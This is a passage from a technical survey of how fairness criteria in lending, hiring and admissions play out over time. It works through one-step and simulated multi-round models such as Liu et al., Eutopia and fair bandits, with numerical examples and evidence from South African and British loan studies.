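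Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a bank loses the amount lent when a borrower defaults but earns only interest when one repays. This argument is less convincing for high-interest loans. A lender that charges enough interest to break even at a 45% repayment rate would approve everyone in the original group B and lower the mean by 6 points.

The result also doesn't cover inequality. In the original example, the profit-maximizing lender raises the mean by about 57 points in group A and 10.5 in group B, so the gap between the groups widens. In this model, the harm to good borrowers whom the lender refuses shows up as that wider gap.

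The comparison changes if the lender underestimates how likely a group is to repay. Liu and colleagues show that the lender then approves fewer people from that group under profit maximization and demographic parity, and under equal opportunity given a further condition on the errors. Suppose group B makes up 30% of applicants and the lender underestimates each member's chance of repaying by 15 percentage points. A profit-maximizing lender now refuses everyone in group B, so the group misses out on its gain of 10.5 points. Under parity, the lender approves 50% of applicants instead of 90%, and the group's mean rises by 12.75 points instead of falling by 2.25. The case for a fairness criterion is therefore stronger when there is good reason to think lenders underestimate a group, as they may when they have little data on it.

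The paper also proposes dropping the fairness criteria and choosing the policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's mean score, within a limit on how much profit the lender gives up. In the example, this means approving the top 50% of group B, if the limit allows. The extra loans raise the group's mean by another 2.25 points and, for every 100 applicants in the group, cost the lender 15 times the profit on one repaid loan. The proposal requires an accurate model of how loans change borrowers, which would have to come from forecasts or experiments.

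### The experiment on 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on a Federal Reserve sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. They estimated how scores were distributed among Black and white consumers and how often people with each score paid their debts. They counted a person as defaulting if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Black consumers made up 18% of the simulated population.

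When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of Black consumers, while profit maximization and equal opportunity raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three policies lowered it, because the lender was more cautious and made fewer loans overall.

The repayment rates in this experiment come from data, but the score changes of +75 and −150 are assumptions, and the outcome depends heavily on them. If a repayment added 150 points, lending to 90% of group B in the earlier example would raise the group's mean by 42 points. If it added only 37.5, even lending to just the top 50% would lower the mean by about 2. The experiment shows that parity can cause a decline with realistic score distributions, but not whether it would have done so in the American credit market of 2003.

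### One step, and only the mean

Liu and colleagues model only one round of lending. They reason that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's decisions. But borrowers apply again with their new scores, and simulations of lending over many rounds track the effects on those borrowers.

The mean also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed. When the lender approves 90 of every 100 people in group B, 59 repay and gain 75 points each, and 31 default and lose 150 each. The mean falls even though almost twice as many people gain as lose. A policy can also raise the mean while seriously harming some borrowers. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a simulation study of long-run fairness, similarly points out that two groups can have the same average wealth even when a few people in one group receive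 most of its loans. The study therefore counts the loans that each of 12,000 simulated people per group receives.

### What refusal does to applicants

Liu and colleagues assume that a refused applicant's score stays the same on average. They acknowledge that a denied credit inquiry can lower a score, but say the effect is small compared with that of a default. The assumption is still common. For instance, refused applicants keep their scores in the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

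If refusal harms applicants, the ranking of policies can reverse. Suppose each refusal lowers an applicant's credit score by 50 points, perhaps because someone who can't repair a car loses a job and falls behind on other debts. The most profitable policy, which approves 20% of group B, now lowers the group's mean score by 29.5 points. Approving 50% lowers it by 12.25 points, and approving 90% lowers it by 7.25. Liu and colleagues show how to add such an effect to the model, but their main results then hold only if the most profitable policy does not lower the mean score, and here it does.

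The best evidence on how refusing a loan affects applicants comes from a randomized experiment in South Africa. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) worked with a lender that charged low-income workers about 200% a year on four-month loans. In late 2004, loan officers identified 787 new applicants whom they would normally have narrowly rejected. A computer randomly selected 325 of them for approval, but the officers approved only 53% of those, compared with 2% of the others. Comparing the two full groups therefore understates the effect of getting a loan by roughly half.

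Six to twelve months later, people in the group assigned to approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes, and were less likely to have gone hungry. They also reported more stress, although symptoms of depression fell among men, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. The refused applicants had not simply borrowed the money elsewhere. The additional loans appeared to be profitable, though much less so than the lender's usual ones.

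For these applicants, refusal was clearly worse than a loan. But an experiment like this measures only the difference between the two, and can't separate the benefit of a loan from the damage of a refusal because it has no third group that never needed to borrow. Researchers can use the difference to compare lending policies, but to say that a policy actively harms applicants, they also need to know what would have happened without any lending decision.

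### Whether a credit score measures well-being

Karlan and Zinman's results also cast doubt on the credit score as a measure of how borrowers are doing. After 15 to 27 months, people assigned to approval were more likely to have a score, but their average score was no higher or lower. Anyone who tracked only that average would have missed the improvements in work, income and food.

A score can also fall without any change in how reliably someone pays. Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania (2021), in *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness*, found that borrowing from a British high-cost lender reduced people's credit scores and their later bank credit, but did not affect how well they repaid debts. Borrowers whom the credit system already classed as high-risk did not suffer this drop. The loan apparently made the others look riskier to banks. They lost access to cheaper credit, which is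 a different harm from financial distress.

Sometimes the score does reflect distress. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, studied nearly all British payday loans from 2012 and 2013, whose annual interest rates averaged around 500%. They compared first-time applicants who scored just above a lender's cut-off with those who scored just below it. The two groups were very similar, but those just above were 45 percentage points more likely to get a loan within a week.

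For two or three months, the loans slightly reduced borrowers' chance of money trouble. After six to twelve months, they had raised the chance of missing a payment on another debt by 31 percentage points. Borrowers were also about 13 percentage points more likely to exceed their overdraft limits, and their credit scores had fallen by about 26 points.

These lenders set their cut-offs to make a profit, but loans at the cut-off left people worse off. This conflicts with the assumption that profitable loans also help borrowers, although it doesn't prove that payday lending lowered the average score of all borrowers. The harm was smaller for people with better scores, as the outcome curve predicts. Britain has capped payday loan prices since 2015, so the effects may be different now.

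The South African and British results conflict. The South African loans lasted four months, while the average British payday loan lasted 17 days and accepted customers took about six a year. These differences might explain why the results conflict, and they mean that a lender needs evidence about its own loans to know whether approving more people at the margin will help them.

### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

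Liu and colleagues show that a fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to help. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether a policy that puts more weight on fairness might instead turn out better for the applicants and the lender once it has changed the population. They build on *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which treats each party's interests separately and warns that fair predictions do not generally lead to fair outcomes.

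Before deployment, the lender chooses the policy that minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathcal{F}$$

on existing data, where $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss, $\mathcal{F}$ is unfairness and $\lambda$ is the fairness weight, between 0 and 1. A higher weight makes the policy fairer on those data but costs the lender money. Each policy then changes applicants' scores, and Valdrighi and colleagues evaluate it again on the population it has produced. One fairness weight dominates another if, on this second evaluation, it does at least as well on both loss and unfairness and strictly better on one.

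They consider two notions of fairness. Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, aims to lower the refusal rate of whichever group is refused more often. Egalitarian fairness aims to close the gap between the groups' refusal rates, which a lender can also do by refusing more people in the group with the lower rate.

Under Rawlsian fairness, every weight below some positive level is provably dominated if approving a disadvantaged applicant at the lender's break-even point makes that person, on average, cheaper for the lender to deal with next time than refusing them would.

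A small fairness weight lowers the cut-off for the disadvantaged group, so the lender approves some people just below its break-even point. These loans cost it almost nothing, because at the break-even point a loan neither gains nor loses money.

Some of these borrowers repay and become better customers. Suppose again that a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, and that repaying raises a borrower's chance of repaying the next loan from 80% to 88%. If a repaid loan earns 1, the expected profit on that next loan is 5 × 0.88 − 4 = 0.4. The borrower has an 80% chance of repaying the first loan, so making it adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to the lender's expected profit in the next round. A borrower who defaults causes no further loss, because the lender can refuse their next application. If the lender had refused this borrower at the start, it would have earned nothing from them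 in either round.

The group does not end up with more refusals than before. The newly approved people who repay stay above the cut-off. Those who default may fall below it, but the lender would have refused them anyway.

When refusals cost the lender nothing, as in ordinary lending, the condition holds whenever repaying one loan makes a person more likely to repay the next. This seems plausible for many borrowers, but the payday results suggest it isn't true of every loan.

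Egalitarian fairness also requires the lender's gain from the disadvantaged group to exceed any loss from refusing profitable applicants in the better-off group. The disadvantaged group must not overtake the other, or the gap could widen in the opposite direction.

### The 2026 experiment on the same data

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants from the 2003 credit data, 12% of them Black and the rest white. In the main tests, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned and took 150 points off the borrower's score, and a refusal took off 50. They varied the reward for repayment:

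| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this level are dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The most profitable cut-off for Black applicants on the original data was about 655, and the cut-off for white applicants did not change. The more a repaid loan helps a borrower, the further the lender can lower its cut-off before the advantage disappears. The weights can't be read directly as amounts of money, because the researchers rescaled both objectives.

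Egalitarian fairness brought no such benefit for the lender. With 75 points for a repayment, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 as the weight approached 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, so the lost business outweighed the gain from Black applicants, and the lender did best with a weight of zero.

The figures in the table probably overstate how far a lender would want to lower its cut-off. The second evaluation includes the lender's loss on the changed population, but not its first-round loss from the loans that changed that population. The first-round loss is too small to matter very close to the break-even point, but it matters a lot further down. In the earlier example, a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying loses 0.5 on average. If repaying raised that chance to 78%, the next loan would still lose money. The theorem's basic conclusion, that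 some extra weight on fairness is better than none, still holds when first-round losses are included, but a cut-off of 550 might be too low.

These results also measure borrowers' interests only by refusals, but a group can be refused less often and still have lower scores. In the simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. The expected score therefore rises when the chance of repayment is above 67%, while the lender needs 83% to break even. Loans between those two thresholds lose the lender money at first but raise borrowers' scores on average. If a refusal also lowers a borrower's score by 50 points, a loan is better than a refusal for anyone with at least a 44% chance of repaying.

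This also explains how the 2018 and 2026 papers can both be right. Raising a group's approval rate slightly above the most profitable level moves the group up the outcome curve, but full demographic parity can raise the rate past the curve's peak, where more approvals make outcomes worse.

Like the 2018 model, this one covers a single step. It also uses a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid in lending. Valdrighi and colleagues add that a fairer policy can be justified even when it doesn't raise the lender's profit.

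### Gains that come from borrowers' decline

A lender can also score better on the second evaluation by harming people, depending on how the evaluation measures loss. Many developers judge a model by accuracy, which counts both approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid as errors.

A lender's decisions can become more accurate because defaulting on earlier loans has made some borrowers less likely to repay. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender has a 50% chance of being wrong whether it approves or refuses the loan. The lender approves it. If the applicant repays, their chance of repaying another loan stays at 50%, but if they default, it falls to 20%. After a default, the lender refuses the next application and has only a 20% chance of being wrong. The expected error rate therefore falls from 50% on the first application to 0.5 ×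 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35% on the second.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in an extreme case in which a default lowered a borrower's score by 150 points and no score could rise. As the fairness weight rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and the average chance of repayment among Black applicants fell. The lender's accuracy improved, so larger fairness weights could beat small ones on both accuracy and fairness, but its net profit on the loans it made never improved. The effect would usually be weaker in practice because real borrowers can raise their scores, but higher accuracy after deployment still does not show that the people affected are doing better.

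Equal opportunity has a similar weakness when refusals do lasting damage. Suppose 100 patients in a group would respond to a treatment and a clinic approves 60 of them. The other 40 get sicker, and a year later only 10 of them would still respond. If the 60 treated patients would also still respond and the clinic approves the same 60 again, its approval rate among people who would benefit rises from 60% to 86% (60 out of 70), even though it has treated nobody new. To detect this, an auditor would need to track how many people in each group could still benefit, as well as the share of them the clinic approves.

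## Lending and participation simulated over many rounds

Researchers study lending over many rounds mostly through simulation, because a real test could take years and might require a lender to use a policy it expects to harm people.

Eutopia, a lending simulator from 2026, has 12,000 men and 12,000 women whose starting wealth is estimated from US census records. In each round, the program works out who applies, the lender approves or refuses them, and the approved borrowers repay or default according to a risk the lender can't see. Suppose a woman asks for $30,000 and has a 10% chance of defaulting. The lender charges 18% interest and loses the whole loan if she defaults, so its expected profit is 0.9 × $5,400 − 0.1 × $30,000 = $1,860. If she repays, her wealth rises by 17% of the loan, or $5,100. The program updates her wealth and the lender's records, and the next round begins.

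### Equal rates every year, unequal totals

Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes a simpler lending simulator by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues at Google. Two groups start with different credit scores, which rise after a repaid loan and fall after a default. One bank sets its cut-offs purely for profit, while another looks for the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy equal opportunity in every round.

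Over 100 rounds, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group than the profit-maximizing bank did. It made more risky loans to that group, and the credit gap between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. In Liu and colleagues' one-step experiment on credit data from 2003, the two policies raised the disadvantaged group's average score by similar amounts. The two studies used different settings, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason their results differ.

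The disadvantaged group also received far more loans from the equal-opportunity bank. Srinivasan concludes that this bank was better for the group as measured by loans, but worse as measured by credit scores. The number of repaid loans would be a more informative measure than either.

The simulation also showed that equal opportunity in every round does not add up to equal opportunity over the whole period. Suppose a lender approves 50% of the good borrowers in each group in the first year and 90% in the second:

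| | Good borrowers, year 1 | Approved | Good borrowers, year 2 | Approved | Approved over both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 100 | 400 | 360 | 77% |
| Group B | 200 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 63% |

The lender passes an audit in each year but fails one that covers both years. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which combining data changes the result of a comparison. The two-year figure draws attention to the fall in the number of good borrowers from group B, which neither yearly audit would reveal. But it isn't necessarily a better measure of fairness, because in each year a good borrower had the same chance of getting a loan in either group.

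### Six fairness objectives in Eutopia

*Simulating Eutopia* compares a lender that pursues only profit with lenders that also pursue one of six fairness objectives. Each lender tries to maximize

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t \pm \gamma\, C_t\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the profit in round $t$, $C_t$ is a fairness measure and $\gamma$ is its weight. The measure uses either each group's average wealth or, for equal opportunity, the approval rate among its creditworthy members. The lender can try to raise the sum of the two groups' figures, raise the lower one, or shrink the gap between them, which makes six combinations. In the standard version, the weight rises while the lender misses its fairness target and falls once it meets it.

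The lenders in the table use a learning method that accounts for how a policy changes who applies later. Each trained for 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds, then kept learning while it lent for 3,000 more. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Fairness objective | Profit, compared with profit-only lender | Final wealth gap | Loans per man / woman | Men / women who never got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
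| Shrink wealth gap | 17% | $72,000, men ahead | 243 / 227 | 0% / 0% |
| Shrink wealth gap, fixed weight | 65% | $47,000, men ahead | 174 / 161 | 1% / 1% |
| Raise poorer group's wealth | 17% | $3.1 million, women ahead | 80 / 790 | 0% / 0% |
| Raise total wealth | 63% | $2.0 million, women ahead | 71 / 512 | 6% / 0% |
| Equal opportunity: shrink gap | 99% | $1.1 million, men ahead | 318 / 80 | 24% / 21% |
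| Equal opportunity: raise lower rate | 90% | $208,000, men ahead | 231 / 191 | 26% / 15% |
| Equal opportunity: raise sum of rates | 90% | $535,000, men ahead | 265 / 152 | 25% / 17% |

The amounts are unrealistically large because people borrow hundreds of times and never spend their gains, so only the comparisons matter. Men started $13,200 ahead on average, and the profit-only lender widened that gap to about $1.2 million.

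The lender that tried to shrink the equal-opportunity gap did almost the same. It met its target within about 40 episodes, the fairness weight fell to nearly zero, and from then on it effectively maximized profit. It kept meeting the target, so a monthly check of approval rates would have shown no problem. But men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million, and men received four times as many loans per person as women.

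Men applied more because Eutopia's formula gives wealthier groups a higher application rate. If men's average wealth is 10% above the overall average and women's is 10% below it, men's basic application rate is 50% higher than women's. Each approval also encourages further applications from the same group. Even if the lender approves everyone, the gap reaches $3.3 million, and men's wealth grows ten times as fast as women's. If the lender refuses everyone, the gap stays at $13,200. These results depend heavily on the assumption that wealthier groups apply more, and in reality wealthier people may need fewer loans.

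The equal-opportunity objectives also left 24–26% of men and 15–21% of women without a single loan. Among men, 57% received nearly all the loans, and another 15% got about one each. Each person's default risk is fixed for life and depends on starting wealth, so the people who never got a loan were presumably the poorest in each group.

Whether this is unfair depends on what a loan does for them. The riskiest quarter default 20–25% of the time. At a 22.5% default rate, the lender loses about 9 cents per dollar lent and the borrower gains about 13 cents. In Eutopia, borrowers lose nothing when they default, so a loan can only help them. That assumption is too generous, but even if borrowers gained 75 points for repaying and lost 150 for defaulting, as in the one-step experiment, someone who defaults 25% of the time would still gain about 19 points on average.

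Trying to raise the poorer group's wealth backfired in a different way. The lender with this goal first favored women, who then overtook men. It then approved nearly everyone, and the application process widened the women's lead. Only the two lenders that penalized a wealth gap in either direction kept the groups' wealth close.

The researchers recommend penalizing the wealth gap with a fixed weight, which kept about two-thirds of the profit. This recommendation is weaker than it looks, partly because in the table's gaps, runs in which men finished ahead cancel out runs in which women did. With the self-adjusting weight, the gap within a run averaged $252,000, compared with $72,000 in the table. When the researchers doubled the strength of the population's response, that average rose to about $1.2 million, and the gap varied widely between runs. They did not report this test for the fixed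 weight.

It's also doubtful that a lender needs the special learning method. A standard reinforcement-learning method called policy gradient approved nearly everyone under five of the six objectives, so the finding about people who never got a loan doesn't apply to it. But with the wealth-gap penalty, another standard method, soft actor-critic, earned slightly more than the recommended lender and ended with a gap of only $8,000. The researchers reject it as a baseline because it mostly ignored the fairness objectives and settled on a fixed cut-off, but that matters less than the results to a lender choosing a policy.

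Eutopia also bases creditworthiness on predicted income, not repayment, and gives men and women the same spread of default risk. Its equal-opportunity lenders therefore don't equalize approval among people who would repay.

### Users who leave

In Eutopia, a group's wealth and past approvals affect how often its members apply. In other models, people leave when a system serves them badly. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered services such as speech recognition, which often makes more mistakes with minority accents. Frustrated users stop using the service and supplying it with data, so the next version may serve their group even worse.

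In their model, the expected number of users in group $k$ changes from one round to the next by

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss (a measure of how badly the service performs for it), $\nu$ is the share of users who stay, and $b_k$ is the number of new users. If the share who leave equals the error rate and 1,000 new users arrive each round, a group with a 10% error rate settles at 1,000/0.1 = 10,000 users. A group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000.

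Developers usually train a model to minimize average loss, which gives larger groups more influence. This can turn a chance difference into a lasting one. Suppose a service uses one setting for everyone, group A wants it at +1 and group B at −1. A user's loss is the squared distance from the setting they want, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stays each round. With equal groups, the best average setting is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. Now suppose A happens to gain a few users, $\delta$, and B loses as many. The service moves its setting slightly toward A, and in the next round A's surplus is about

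$$\delta' \approx e^{-1}(\delta + 2\delta) = \frac{3}{e}\,\delta \approx 1.10\,\delta$$

The first $\delta$ is the extra users, and the $2\delta$ arises because the setting moved in A's favor. The surplus grows by 10% a round and doubles about every seven rounds. Had the service kept its setting at 0, the surplus would have shrunk to 37% of its previous size each round.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar case with two groups. One rule worked well for both, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time for the other. The groups started with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, so an audit in the first round would have found the service fair. After about 300 rounds of retraining, accuracy for one group had collapsed in most runs.

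Their remedy is to train for the worst case instead of the average. The developer chooses the smallest group share worth protecting, and the method limits the loss of every group at least that large, without needing to know who belongs to it. In practice, the model minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)^2\right]$$

where $\ell$ is a user's loss and $\eta$ is a cut-off. Losses below the cut-off don't count, and large losses count heavily. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%.

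Worst-case training can greatly increase the majority's loss. If 90% of users want −1 and 10% want +1, the setting that minimizes average loss is −0.8, which gives the majority a loss of 0.04 and the minority a loss of 3.24. Worst-case training gives a setting of 0 instead, which lowers the minority's loss to 1 but raises the majority's loss to 1 and the average from 0.36 to 1.

The researchers also ran a test with real people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, then collected 1,000 responses from online workers asked to retype tweets in one of the two dialects. For African-American English, worst-case training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell only slightly for Standard American English. In the retention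 model, the higher retention for African-American English would eventually double that group's size, since the share who leave each round falls from 30% to 15%. But the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and they only said whether they would stay. The researchers simulated the later rounds.

Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. Lending simulations can still model people leaving. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates loan applicants who belong to a social network and can opt out. One fairness method, based on a causal model, kept participation balanced between the two groups and lowered long-term unfairness.

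### People who stop trying to qualify

People can also respond to a decision agent before they apply, by deciding whether to train for a job or build up a credit record. Economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modeled this in 1993. As *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (2020) explains, employers in the 1993 model believe that fewer workers in one group have invested in their skills, so they give that group fewer good jobs. Members of the group then expect to gain less from investing, so fewer of them invest, which makes the employers' belief accurate.

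Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extended the model to algorithms that use many features. A person in group $g$ invests if

$$w\,(\text{TPR}_g - \text{FPR}_g) > C$$

where $w$ is the value of being selected and $C$ is the person's cost of qualifying. TPR is the share of the group's qualified people that the employer selects, and FPR is the share of its unqualified people that it selects. What matters is how much qualifying improves a person's chances. A high selection rate alone gives people no reason to invest.

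This example shows how two identical groups can end up with very different outcomes. Suppose people's costs are spread evenly between zero and the full value of the job. On a test, qualified people pass 40% of the time and unqualified people fail 80% of the time. All other results are unclear. The employer loses six times as much on an unqualified hire as it gains on a qualified one.

If the employer believes that 80% of group A is qualified, it expects 48 qualified and 4 unqualified people in every 100 applicants to have unclear results, so it hires all 52. Qualifying then raises a person's chance of a job from 20% to 100%, which is enough for 80% of the group to qualify. If the employer believes that only 40% of group B is qualified, it expects 24 qualified and 12 unqualified people to have unclear results, so it rejects all 36. Qualifying then raises a person's chance of a job from 0%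 to 40%, so only 40% of the group qualifies.

Both beliefs are correct, which makes this harder to fix than the five-loan lender's false beliefs. More data about group B would only confirm that fewer of its members are qualified. But both sides would gain from a change. If the employer hired group B's unclear cases for one round, then for every 100 applicants it would lose 48 times the profit on a good hire. Once group B's workers saw this and 80% of them qualified, the employer would earn an extra 40 times that profit in each later round. A small employer might not try this, since its hiring alone would hardly change what workers expect.

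Quotas can reduce the share of group B that is qualified. The employer hires 84% of group A. If a quota requires it to match that rate in group B, it must also hire many people who failed the test, and qualifying then raises a person's chance of a job by only 27 percentage points. The qualified share falls from 40% to 27% and then toward 20%. Coate and Loury called this effect patronization, according to *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (2021).

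A common standard for both groups might help. In the example, if group B makes up less than a third of applicants, an employer that ignores group membership will hire everyone with an unclear result, and 80% of group B will qualify. If group B is larger than that, the employer will reject unclear cases from both groups, and group A's qualified share will fall to 40%. Liu and colleagues similarly find that separate rules work very well if each group's rule identifies its qualified people perfectly, but otherwise can keep the qualified share low in a group that starts with few qualified members.

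They find stronger support for subsidizing the cost of qualifying, which raises the disadvantaged group's qualification rate even when the employer's test is imperfect. In the example, halving the cost for group B would lead 80% of its members to qualify even under the strict standard. The employer would then relax the standard, and the subsidy could end.

Fairness requirements can also encourage people. A 2020 paper quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* found that the same requirement can have opposite effects in different settings. The requirement helps when the "leg-up" from being selected outweighs the loss of motivation. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes checking whether rejected people in each group have the same chance of qualifying after a given amount of effort, since that chance is probably what motivates them.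 Two groups can have equal approval rates even though the people rejected in one group are much further from the cut-off.

### Equal groups that separate by chance

The groups in the hiring example differ only in what employers believe about them. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ask whether chance alone can make groups diverge when they start out identical and there are no such beliefs.

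In their model, a college admits a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of each generation. Everyone is either a high type or a low type, and the college takes high types first. People of the same type have the same chance of admission in either group. An admitted person becomes a high type with probability $p$. A rejected high type stays high with a smaller probability, and a rejected low type stays low. The next generation inherits these types.

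On average, the groups end up equal, each with a share $\alpha p$ of high types. If the college has room for 30% of people ($\alpha = 0.3$) and $p$ is 0.9, that share is 27%. But chance keeps making the groups unequal, especially when they are small and places are scarce. If the college has room for 10% of people and each group has only ten members, nearly all the high types can at some point belong to one group.

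These gaps close slowly. Near the long-run average, the model's equations imply that a gap shrinks each generation by a factor of

$$\frac{p\,(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha p}$$

With the values above, this is 0.86, so a gap takes nearly five generations to halve. An accidental lead lasts longer when college leads to success more reliably. If $p$ is 0.99, for example, halving takes about 48 generations.

Pokharel and colleagues then add a small network advantage. Members of the group with more high types gain an extra chance, $\epsilon$, of becoming or remaining high types even if the college rejects them, perhaps because successful friends help them find work. Now the gap no longer closes. With $\epsilon$ at 0.03, and assuming that rejected people otherwise become low types, the equations give the leading group about 35% high types and the other about 20%. If $\epsilon$ reaches

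$$\frac{2\alpha(1-p)}{1-2\alpha}$$

or 0.15 here, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no college places. Both groups were identical at the start, and the college's rule was fair in every generation.

In a more detailed simulation with 500 people per group and continuous abilities (starting standard deviation of 1), a small average network boost of 0.06 gave the leading group about 60% of places in the long run. Boosts of at least 0.24 often gave it over 70%. Extra places reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it. The researchers acknowledge that they left out forces that pull families back toward the average, which could shrink the gap considerably. The advantage goes to whichever group is ahead, so in small groups the lead might switch by chance.

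These results are more worrying for promotions or fellowships with a few dozen candidates than for a national lender. They also mean that a system that reaches parity may later lose it.

### Which results hold up, and the missing data

In both lending simulations, equal rates in each round can leave unequal totals, even though the simulations differ on whether a default hurts the borrower. This only requires the number of applicants or good borrowers to change differently in the two groups, so it probably happens in real lending too.

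Conclusions about particular policies are much less certain. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the profit-only bank left a smaller credit gap than the equal-opportunity bank. But in Eutopia, where wealth affects who applies, the profit-only lender was about as bad as the worst equal-opportunity lender. Whether an early lead grows also depends on how strongly people respond. In the example with one setting for everyone, the lead grows by a factor of 1.10 each round. If users were 30% more sensitive to loss, the factor would be about 0.98 and the lead would shrink, because more users from both groups would leave each round and equal numbers of newcomers would replace them.

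None of these studies compares its results with data that follow real borrowers through repeated decisions. Eutopia uses census records for its starting population and simulates the loans. Liu and colleagues ran their lending simulation on the 2003 credit scores, which describe a population at one time and don't record how people responded to a lender's policy.

*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) comes closer to the mortgage market by using Home Mortgage Disclosure Act records and data from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. The public disclosure records include refusals and the applicant's race, but they don't link one person's applications over time. Fannie Mae's data track loans after approval, so they leave out refused applicants. Researchers can use both sources to set up a simulation, but not to check its predictions for a refused applicant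 five years later.

The South African experiment and the British payday study followed real applicants, including people whom lenders refused, but for about two years at most. They measured the effects of one initial decision, not of a policy that changed as the lender learned. A large lender could supply some of the missing evidence from its own records, because many customers apply again. It would still need a way to find the people who went elsewhere or stopped applying.

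## Fairness requirements for bandits and reinforcement learning

A developer can build a fairness requirement into the learning process, so that the agent must satisfy it while it is still learning who will succeed. Some requirements apply to every decision, and others only to results over a long period.

### Never favoring a worse option

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, proposed a requirement for bandits that later work calls meritocratic fairness. The agent may select one option with a higher probability than another only if that option really is better:

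$$\pi_t(i) > \pi_t(j) \quad \text{only if} \quad \mu_i > \mu_j$$

Here $\pi_t(i)$ is the probability that the agent selects option $i$ in round $t$, and $\mu_i$ is that option's true expected reward. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this condition must hold for every pair of options in every round.

An agent that knew the best option and always chose it would satisfy the requirement with no apparent loss of reward, but both learning rules in the lending example can break it. A greedy lender can drop a good group after five unlucky loans and keep lending to worse ones. A lender that adds a bonus for uncertainty can favor a group only because it knows little about that group.

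Suppose an employer fills one job per round through three agencies, Ames, Birch and Cole. Based on past hires, it is confident that between 60% and 80% of Ames's candidates succeed. The interval is 50% to 70% for Birch and 10% to 30% for Cole. Because the intervals for Ames and Birch overlap, Birch could be the better agency, so the employer must use the two equally often. Cole's whole interval lies below the other two, so the employer can drop Cole.

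Equal treatment can also spread along a chain of overlapping intervals. Suppose the employer has made few hires so far through a fourth agency, Dunn, whose interval of 0.25 to 0.55 overlaps with both Birch's and Cole's. Ames must get the same share of jobs as Birch, Birch the same as Dunn, and Dunn the same as Cole. The employer therefore has to use Cole as often as Ames, although it is already sure that Ames is better. This lasts until further hires narrow Dunn's interval enough to break the chain.

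With $k$ options and $T$ rounds, the regret of Joseph and colleagues' algorithm is at most of order

$$\sqrt{k^3\,T\,\ln(Tk/\delta)}$$

The fair algorithm's average loss per round becomes small only after well over $k^3$ rounds, whereas ordinary bandit algorithms need about $k$. Joseph and colleagues also prove that every fair algorithm needs about $k^3$ rounds in the worst case.

In the worst case, the agencies' success rates are spread evenly between one-third and two-thirds. With ten agencies, neighboring rates differ by about 3 percentage points, and the employer needs roughly 1,700 hires from each agency, or 17,000 in total, to tell which of two neighboring rates is higher. With 20 agencies, the differences are half as large, so each agency needs four times as many hires, and the total rises to about 138,000. Until then, the employer has to choose at random, and half of its hires succeed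 instead of the two-thirds it would get from the best agency. The requirement is practical for an agent that chooses among a handful of groups, but not for one that chooses among hundreds of narrow categories.

When the agent chooses among individuals, how long a fair algorithm takes to learn depends on how their features predict success. If the prediction is a weighted sum of features, a fair algorithm can learn it in a reasonable time. If people succeed only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a college degree and no previous default, a fair algorithm can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features.

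Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* that meritocratic fairness forbids favoring a worse option but doesn't require the agent to favor a better one. An employer choosing between a man and a woman could always hire the man when he is the better candidate and toss a coin when she is. If each is better half the time, men get 75% of the jobs. This policy satisfies meritocratic fairness, even though a simple audit of selection rates would reveal the disparity.

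### Rare cases and faked ratings

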